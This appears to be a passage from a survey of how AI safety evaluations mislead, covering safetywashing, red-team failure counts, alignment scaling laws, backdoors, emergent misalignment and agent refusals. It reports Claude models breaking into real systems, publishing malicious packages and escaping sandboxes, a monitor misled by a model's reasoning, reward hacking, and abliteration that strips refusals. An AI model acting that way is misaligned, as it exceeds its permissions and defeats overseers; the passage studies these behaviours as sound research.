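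Agreement between benchmarks can mislead too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to study why two benchmarks rank models alike. When they divided the benchmarks into two formats, by whether a language model graded free-form answers, sharing a format strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), but claiming to measure the same concept didn't (−0.06). With three formats, a shared concept also mattered, but only half as much as a shared format. Two refusal tests may therefore agree partly because the same kind of judge graded both. The benchmarks don't cover every concept in every format, so the analysis can't fully separate the two influences.

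### A safer model or a more capable one

Developers often report that a new model scores higher than the last one on safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how closely these scores follow a model's general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differed most:

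$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled score on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test. Tests that separate the models well get larger weights. The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then compared its ranking of the models with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means they are reversed.

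| Safety benchmark (higher score = safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (giving answers people prefer) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval (treating groups equally in decisions) | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | −87.5% |

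The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks follow general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test does. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general ability. A developer can raise those scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as safety progress.

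The obvious protection is to compare a model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues use the example of the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. It is the sum of a calibration error, which measures whether the stated confidence is justified, and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more questions right. Across chat models, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly measures capability. When the model is held fixed, the score may isolate calibration quite well. But earlier norms of this kind have eroded, so Ren and colleagues don't rely on researchers to follow this one and recommend benchmarks designed to be independent of capability.

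Comparing techniques on the same model doesn't solve the problem at the bottom of the table. A technique that makes a model forget things in general will also make it forget dangerous knowledge, which lowers its WMDP score and makes it look safer. One honesty steering method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, and on WMDP it might look like a defence against bioweapons. Any safety score that falls with general capability should therefore be reported with a capability score.

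The use of correlations drew an objection. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the findings on the LessWrong forum, where the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that correlation and slope answer different questions. Correlation shows how reliably a safety score rises with capability. The slope shows how far it rises:

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{safety}}}{s_{\text{capability}}}$$

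where r is the correlation and each s is a standard deviation across models. (This holds for ordinary correlations. The paper's are correlations of ranks, so it is only a guide.) Take two benchmarks with r = 0.8, one on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and one on which it is 15. A model that is one standard deviation more capable should gain 1.6 points on the first and 12 on the second. A safety technique worth 5 points would stand out on the first and disappear among ordinary model improvements on the second. If the worry is that capability gains will pass for safety gains, the slope measures it more directly. The co-author adamk largely agreed, and said the team had used correlations to have one standard metric for every benchmark.

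Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations depend on which models happen to exist. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety can rise together without one causing the other. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. In reply, adamk again accepted the point and suggested calculating correlations among models built with similar techniques.

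Later work supports this. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though with so few models the difference could be due to chance. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, which would be odd if the safety tests measured only capability.

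Desai and colleagues confirmed that scores on some safety benchmarks mainly track model ability, and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often give conflicting results. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Announcements of commercial models often include no other bias result.

### Counting serious failures

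Red-teaming a particular system avoids some of these problems because people try to make the actual safeguards fail, but it produces very few failures to count. For the four classifier systems compared earlier on cost, Cunningham and colleagues report how many queries testers sent and how many serious failures they found. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those counts.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
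|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage screen | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

If failures are rare and independent, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of λ, the chance of finding exactly k is

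$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The interval runs from the λ that gives a 2.5% chance of k or more failures to the λ that gives a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. For two failures, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing them by 226 thousand queries gives 0.001 and 0.032 failures per thousand queries.

All four intervals overlap heavily, but comparing the counts directly is a stronger test. The previous generation and the final system together had 14 failures, and the final system received 22% of their combined queries. If both had the same true failure rate, the final system would have at most one failure about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the two-stage screen, each against the previous generation. The final system and the two-stage screen are practically indistinguishable, since with equal rates a result at least this favourable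 to the final system would occur about half the time.

The rates alone therefore don't establish the ranking. They better support the weaker claim that the three newer designs, as a group, failed less often than the old one. Together the newer designs had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and if the old and new designs had equal failure rates, a split that uneven would occur between 4 and 5 times in 100. Grouping the designs after seeing the numbers weakens this evidence a little.

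Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Four of the attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The testers estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours to develop. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. Testers in the bounty programme found none on the last two systems, even though, for those systems, the programme paid more for attacks that worked on every question. If the previous generation and the last two systems were equally vulnerable to such attacks, there would be about a 5% chance of all four being found on the previous generation. However, experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the two-stage screen, with substantial effort and automated tools.

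Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final system had the highest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. This is weak evidence, because the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time. The final system's average discovery time, also 30 hours, is slightly below the two-stage screen's 33 hours.

The comparison is less certain than the intervals suggest because the tests differed in several ways. The classifiers guarded different models, starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ending with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000, stopped deducting testers' credits for queries, and showed testers sample questions with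 their rubrics. Seeing the rubrics should help testers succeed. Ending the deductions may have encouraged testers to send more queries for each idea, which would lower the failure rate without making the system safer.

The queries aren't independent either. One tester may use thousands of them to refine a single attack, and one good idea can produce several related failures. So the evidence is closer to a few dozen sustained efforts than to hundreds of thousands of separate trials, and the true uncertainty is wider than the Poisson intervals.

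### When a test finds nothing

The final system had no failures of the worst kind, an attack that answers all eight questions, in 198,000 queries. That does not make the rate zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, rates up to about 3/n are still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For 198,000 queries, the limit is about 1 in 66,000.

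It takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Suppose two techniques for making agents safer each pass 3,000 tests with no failures. Each could still fail up to once in 1,000 runs. In a service with 10 million runs a year, that could mean anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures, and the tests give no reason to prefer either technique. They do rule out a failure rate of 1%, which is useful if the untreated model fails 5% of the time.

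The limit also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit applies only to how often failures happen and puts no cap on how bad the first one would be. For rare disasters, a small difference in measured failure rates can therefore matter less than what happens when the safeguard fails.

Even an accurate measure of how often jailbreak attempts succeed can understate the danger, because anyone who finds an attack that works on every question can reuse or share it. The number of hours a skilled team needs to find such an attack may be a better guide to risk than the share of queries that succeed.

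The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble the conditions of use. More trials of the same kind do nothing to check it.

### Audits that gave no warning

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and explained away strong evidence that they were real.

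Anthropic audits every model before release, but it writes that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour and described them in earlier reports. However, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. A low failure rate in the existing audits therefore could not show that the risk was low in such an exercise.

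Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its pre-release tests. In the first, the model can complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the exercise's stated limits. In the second, an agent can finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The third is a simplified version of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The figures are the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, tried to escape, or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

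| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible hacking exercise | 27% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Sandbox escape | 70% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across these tests, but its figures for sandbox escape are higher for Sonnet 4.6, and the third scenario doesn't distinguish between the models. The third scenario can still detect the behaviour, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

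These percentages don't predict how often models would misbehave in ordinary use. An automated auditor tries to draw out the bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in practice. The hacking scenario was simulated, and every model that did severe harm in it had described the situation as fake in some way. The test doesn't distinguish models that behave badly only in simulations from models that can't tell simulations from reality, which would be a bigger problem.

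Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The rule of three's upper bound on the rate of further incidents, about 1 in 160 million, means very little because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model had an impossible task and an open connection, which is probably far smaller. The result also depends on the scan noticing every case. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate the incidents separately.

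The assessment includes an example of a judge changing the result. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the acting model's written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

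When severe failures are too rare to count, evaluators can track a milder, more common form instead. Anthropic looked for mild cases of biased reasoning, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, and found them in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, which is often enough to compare models with some precision. But the rates didn't consistently match how models behaved in the tests, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild form relates to the severe one.

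Weak measurements of risk have already affected a choice between techniques. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. For one, it used early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a job. For the other, it left those tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now believes leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic built that test from scenarios that had produced biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, so it may exaggerate the difference.

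## Why effects change with the model, the setting and later training

SafeChain halved one reasoning model's harmful answers but had no effect on another's. A technique's effect can also depend on the model's size, the user's language, the wording of the prompt, whether the model is using tools, and any later training. An effect transfers if it is about as large in the new setting.

Checking for transfer takes four measurements, with and without the technique in each of two settings:

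$$\text{change in effect} = (\text{with}_B - \text{without}_B) - (\text{with}_A - \text{without}_A)$$

Suppose a technique raises the share of safe answers from 60% to 90% in English and from 40% to 70% in Thai. The effect has transferred fully, since it is 30 points in both languages, although the model is still less safe in Thai. If the Thai score had instead risen from 60% to 70%, two thirds of the effect would be missing. Testing only the finished model would not distinguish these cases, because the final scores are the same in both.

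### Model size

Findings about size point both ways, even within one family of models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October, cites a study of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions, errors from shortcuts in the wording fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Canale therefore treats each risk separately and models the "burden" of correcting it as a power law:

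$$B = a N^{\alpha}$$

N is the model's size, and B is the amount of safety training a method needs to reach a fixed target, such as an attack success rate of 10%. The exponent α sets how fast B grows with N. Canale assumes that a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to the model. As models grow, the required training therefore takes a shrinking share of that budget if α is below 1 and a growing share if α is above 1. To allow for error, Canale classifies a risk only when the whole interval for α lies below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1. Otherwise the risk is undetermined.

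The first estimate comes from public data on Pythia models, which other researchers had trained to classify text, for instance as spam. They attacked each classifier with a program that searches for text that fools it, trained the classifier on the successful attacks, and repeated the process. Canale registered an analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. Across eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). For a model ten times larger, that means

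$$10^{0.60} \approx 4.0 \qquad (10^{0.42} \approx 2.6 \ \text{ to } \ 10^{0.78} \approx 6.0)$$

times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to size for these models, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of it to about 0.03%.

However, the exponent reflects the training method as well as the risk, and the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of attack and training and the largest had 5, which plausibly raised the cost for small models and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the change in recipe mattered. When the original researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

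In the second study, Canale used the same recipe to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models of every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (up to 14 billion for the backdoor). The "risky dispositions" in the table are answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, wealth or survival, or resisting correction. For the backdoor, Canale trained the model to give a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for testing several risks at once.

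| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Compute for a model ten times larger | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on classifiers (first study) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times | Shrinking share |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times | Shrinking share |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times | Shrinking share |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | 6.8 times | Undetermined |
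| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | about 10 times | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | no estimate | – | – | Undetermined |

The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model had little to correct. Before correction, it chose the false answer 12% of the time, against a target of 10%, while the smallest model chose it 53% of the time. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the class became undetermined. A similar check hardly changed the exponent for risky dispositions.

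A single training run can be misleading, as it was in the sycophancy experiment. The original plan included only one run at 72 billion parameters, and that run needed far more examples than the 32-billion-parameter model. Between those two sizes alone, the exponent would have been 4.1. Canale then added two more runs, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the next smaller models, so the apparent surge came from one unlucky run. Larger models were also more sycophantic before correction (96% agreement with the user's stated view at 72 billion parameters, 61% at 0.5 billion), but correcting them did not take more examples.

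### Why small models can give the wrong forecast

Even an exponent that is accurate for small models may not hold for larger ones. Suppose correcting one risk costs 10 × N^0.5 and correcting another costs N^1.2, where N is 1 for the smallest model. The total cost for models of size 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 is then about 11, 47, 351 and 4,297. The exponent between neighbouring sizes rises from 0.64 to 0.87 to 1.09 because the faster-growing cost makes up more of the total. A developer who fitted a single power law to the three smaller models would get an exponent of 0.75 and predict less than half the true cost of the largest.

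Canale proves that this happens whenever the total is a sum of such power laws with different exponents. The data on false answers and risky dispositions may show this. The exponent for false answers was −0.05 over all sizes but 0.63 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. For risky dispositions, the corresponding exponents were 0.48 and 0.59. At the largest sizes, the cost may already be growing as fast as the budget.

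The preprint has other limits, most of which Canale lists. The second study scores two-option questions, so some of the correction may come from the model learning the format. It trains small add-on weights instead of the whole model. It also leaves out the work of finding the failures, although evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion or more parameters. Neither study meets the full protocol that the preprint proposes, and Canale makes no claim about today's most capable models.

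### Observed, audited and true alignment

Safety training corrects the failures that developers know about, so a growing number of unknown failures may not show in the usual tests. Canale separates three quantities. Observed alignment is the share of the failures detected by the usual tests that the developer has corrected. Audited alignment also counts failures that an extra audit finds, and true alignment counts every failure. If C is the number of corrected failures, U the number that the usual tests miss, and p the chance that the audit finds each of those, then

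$$A_{\text{observed}} = 1 \qquad A_{\text{audited}} = \frac{C}{C + pU} \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \frac{C}{C + U}$$

on the assumption that the developer corrects everything the usual tests detect. With 90 corrected failures, 30 missed ones and an audit that finds half of them, observed alignment is 100%, audited alignment is 90/105 or 86%, and true alignment is 75%. An audit of this kind can only overestimate true alignment, as long as it raises no false alarms. (An audit that estimates a failure rate from a sample can err in either direction.)

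A developer who knew that the audit found half of all failures (p = 0.5) could double the 15 found to estimate the total. But p is unknown for natural failures. Canale suggests estimating it by planting failures and counting how many the audit finds, but warns that planted failures may be easier to find. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of its models' break-ins, so p was evidently very low for that kind of failure.

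In Canale's simulations, true alignment falls as models grow, whatever the overall exponent, while observed alignment stays at 100%. This result follows from the assumption that undetected failures grow fastest, so it illustrates what could happen but is not evidence that it does.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A training method can also look better or worse depending on how closely the test resembles the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of learning from preferences on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. (It was published at a student workshop of the EACL language-processing conference in March 2026.) One was PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO needs only single answers marked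 good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

All four trained on the same mixture of general instructions and safety examples. The familiar tests came from the same collections as the training data, and the unfamiliar ones from elsewhere. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer, and the team calculated the generalisation gap:

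$$\Delta = \text{share at least as good}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{share at least as good}_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

The methods were about equally factual on familiar instructions, but on unfamiliar ones DPO and KTO did better than the others and plain supervised fine-tuning did worst. PPO and DPO were the safest, while ORPO's safety score dropped sharply on unfamiliar data. PPO had the best balance between keeping answers short and offering a safe alternative when it refused. The order also changed with the randomness setting. KTO was the most factual method when randomness was low, and DPO did surprisingly well when it was higher.

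A small gap is not enough to recommend a method, because one that scores 30% on both kinds of test has no gap but is worse than one that scores 80% and 65%. The gap also combines changes in the method's effect with changes in test difficulty. For unfamiliar safety prompts, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the reference answers, which people then corrected, and it also judged the comparison. If its judgments were biased toward its own style, every method would seem less safe on unfamiliar data. This could enlarge all the gaps, but would not easily explain why ORPO's was the largest.

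The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of the safety comparisons the team checked, so the safety ranking is fairly believable for this model. There is much less reason to expect the same ranking on current models, which are far larger and have usually been trained in several of these ways.

### Language

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether safety training reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. They used harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, translated from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each request, a judge compared the released model's answer with one from a version without refusals. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the version without refusals.

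Developers don't publish their models as they were before safety training, so Yoon and colleagues had to use a substitute. They used versions from which someone had removed the refusals by a method called abliteration. It compares a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests to find a single direction *r* (of length 1) associated with refusing, then removes that direction from the weights:

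$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

The model can then no longer write to that direction and mostly stops refusing. This involves no retraining, so new data can't affect the comparison.

| Model | Safety cost in English | Average extra cost in the other five languages | Extra cost, answers of similar length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
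| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

The paper's summary says the cost is "consistently" higher for non-English users. The table supports this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but it shows almost no difference for Llama-3.3, and for Qwen3 the cost is highest in English.

The win rates also may not show how much safety training itself affects helpfulness. A win rate of 50% means that the judge found the two versions equally helpful on balance. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 average below 50% in every language, so the judge preferred the released model throughout, but by less outside English. For Gemma-3, this is more likely because removing the refusals damaged the model than because safety training had made it that much more helpful on harmless requests. After the removal, Gemma-3's average on ordinary multilingual tests fell from 66.0 to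 62.2, and Qwen3's fell from 69.2 to 65.5.

The main objection to the substitute is that the removal may have done more damage in English than in other languages, which could create a language gap unrelated to safety training. Yoon and colleagues ran several checks for this. The damage on ordinary tests differed little between languages. They also repeated the comparison on 300 everyday requests, where the extra loss outside English fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 for Qwen2.5 and from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma-3. For Qwen2.5, the gap therefore seems specific to requests that sound dangerous, but for Gemma-3, up to a third of it may be general damage.

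Removing refusals also worked better on some models than on others. Afterwards, Gemma-3 gave unsafe answers to 84% of harmful English requests, while Llama-3.3 did so for only 30%. Llama-3.3's language gap may be small partly because the version used for comparison kept much of its safety behaviour.

Counting refusals by the released models avoids relying on the substitute. On the hardest set of 100 harmless requests, Gemma-3 refused 22 in English, 33 in Korean, 37 in Chinese, 41 in Thai, 46 in Arabic and 53 in Vietnamese. For Gemma-3, this is the strongest evidence in the paper that safety training works less well outside English. Refusal counts miss part of the effect, because on the easier sets the released models often answered but gave less useful detail.

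Yoon and colleagues also trained their own pair of models from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then one learned from 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other from 20,000 English safety examples, so the two can be compared without removing refusals. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages (the small models' Korean was too poor to judge). English also had the highest safety cost in the released Qwen3. This check covers only the Qwen3 family, so it can't confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

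Safety training lowered Qwen3's unsafe answers by 72 points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages. These figures give little support to the paper's explanation of Qwen3's pattern, which is that the model's safety mechanism fails to engage outside English.

### Cues from the training data

Changing the context of a question can bring back behaviour that a safety technique appeared to have removed. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give dangerous advice and praise Nazis in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training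 examples so that the bad behaviour seems expected, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction.

To test for a hidden effect, the team asked pairs of matched questions, one plain and one with a cue from the training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though the question didn't ask for a recipe.

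| Training | Plain questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat data | under 0.4% | 22.3% | A template that looks like code |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% | Same |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | near 0% | 0.41% | Same |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% | A mention of preparing class materials |

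The figures are the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. In the last row, each training request gives a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, a technique related to inoculation prompting.

Mixing insecure code with other training data left a large hidden effect, even though a model trained on 90% insecure code gave almost no bad answers to plain questions. Training on good examples afterwards was a better remedy and came close to working. The 0.41% figure is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs), and those ten were concentrated in two questions.

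Inoculation prompting had the least predictable results. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned from bad data to answer as Hitler when a question came in a certain format, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to that format. With inoculation, the rate fell to 1% or less in most training runs, but it was close to 100% when the team used the inoculation prompt again after training. In some runs, "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only wording very close to it brought the persona back.

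Anthropic has reported that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, in tests that did not include the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they do mean that a test without cues can't show whether a technique removed a behaviour or tied it to a cue. Developers can write the right cues if they know what was in the training data, though someone who downloads a finished model usually can't.

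### Agents that choose their own tools

AI agents act through tools such as web searches and terminal commands. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests still refuse them when acting as agents. Their benchmark has 375 harmful tasks, 60 harmless ones and 53 simulated tools. The tasks vary in how many steps they need and how well they hide their purpose. The agent chooses its tools in one version of the test, while in the other it gets the right tool for each step and only fills in the details.

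| Model | Harmful tasks refused, own choice of tools | Harmful tasks refused, tools given | Harmless tasks refused, own choice | Harmless tasks refused, tools given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 91% | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 95% | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 78% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57% | 63% | 3% | 0% |

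Every model refused fewer harmful tasks when it had to choose its own tools than when it was given them. Ma and colleagues conclude that planning suppresses safety behaviour, but the experiment doesn't separate this from two other possible explanations. One is that models are more cautious in general when given the tools. This seems to explain some of the difference for GPT-5-Mini, which also refused far more harmless tasks when given the tools, but it can't explain the result for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which refused no harmless tasks either way. The other is that a list of the right tools makes a harmful plan easier to recognise, which would raise refusals without any change in the amount of planning.

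Agents usually refused less often when a task's purpose was better hidden. Refusals did not fall consistently as tasks grew longer, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes get lost in long tasks and that the benchmark counts this as a refusal. If so, a more capable agent could look less safe only because it can finish the tasks.

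The models answered yes more than 99% of the time when asked beforehand whether a task might cause harm. A safety test of whether a model recognises harmful tasks could therefore give nearly perfect scores to agents that go on to carry out many of them.

### Later training

Developers often train a model further after making it safer, and so do the companies that adapt it for their own use. Running the same safety test before and after each new stage shows whether the earlier effect remains.

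Training unrelated to safety can make a model much less safe. Reasoning training had this effect on Qwen in the Georgia team's experiment, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the training data. LIMO32B's harmful score rose far less than s1.1-32B's. The two versions of Qwen3-235B in the table above may be another case. The version that writes out its reasoning refused 27% of harmful tasks, compared with 74% for the standard version. Ma and colleagues suggest that training for complex planning weakened its safety behaviour, but they compared two finished models, which may differ in other ways.

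Deliberate attacks need very little data. Canale cites findings that ten harmful examples were enough to remove the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that removing about 3% of a model's parameters could compromise its safety with little effect on its usefulness. Canale also cites a finding that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of an answer. These results suggest why later training can undo safety training so easily, though the evidence comes from older models.

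If nobody knows what triggers an unwanted behaviour, it can be much harder to remove than safe behaviour. In Canale's backdoor experiment, 128 to 256 safety examples removed the backdoor's hostile phrase at every model size when half of the examples contained the trigger. When none contained it, the phrase remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale stored the backdoor in frozen add-on weights that the safety training could counteract but not change, so the experiment may exaggerate how well the backdoor would survive ordinary training.

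Dubiński and colleagues report a more realistic case, in which Anthropic researchers gave RLHF safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. Misaligned behaviour disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on tests with agents. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so its effect carried over to similar tests and much less to others.

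### Which causes have good evidence

Experiments that change one thing at a time support two causes. The first is the content of the bad training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on secure code and gave it the same cue about class materials. The model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the cue produces the behaviour only in combination with what a model learns from the insecure code.

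Side effects also depend on whose answers the model learns from. The team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions that came with the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer triggered the misaligned answers. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Adding written reasoning to otherwise identical training examples cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Xie and colleagues had similarly found that rewriting safety examples in the model's own words reduced the loss of reasoning ability. Training on unfamiliar text may therefore cause both kinds of side effect, though neither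 team tested the two together.

Other explanations are still conjectures. Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning teaches a model both a general tendency and one tied to particular cues, and that the remedies mostly remove the general one. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not examine the models' internals to test it. The refusal rates in agents fit the idea that planning competes with safety, but they also fit the other explanations given above. The Qwen3-8B experiment shows that adding English safety data can create a language gap, but not whether safety data in more languages would close it, because no version of the model was trained on such data.

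### Effects that did transfer

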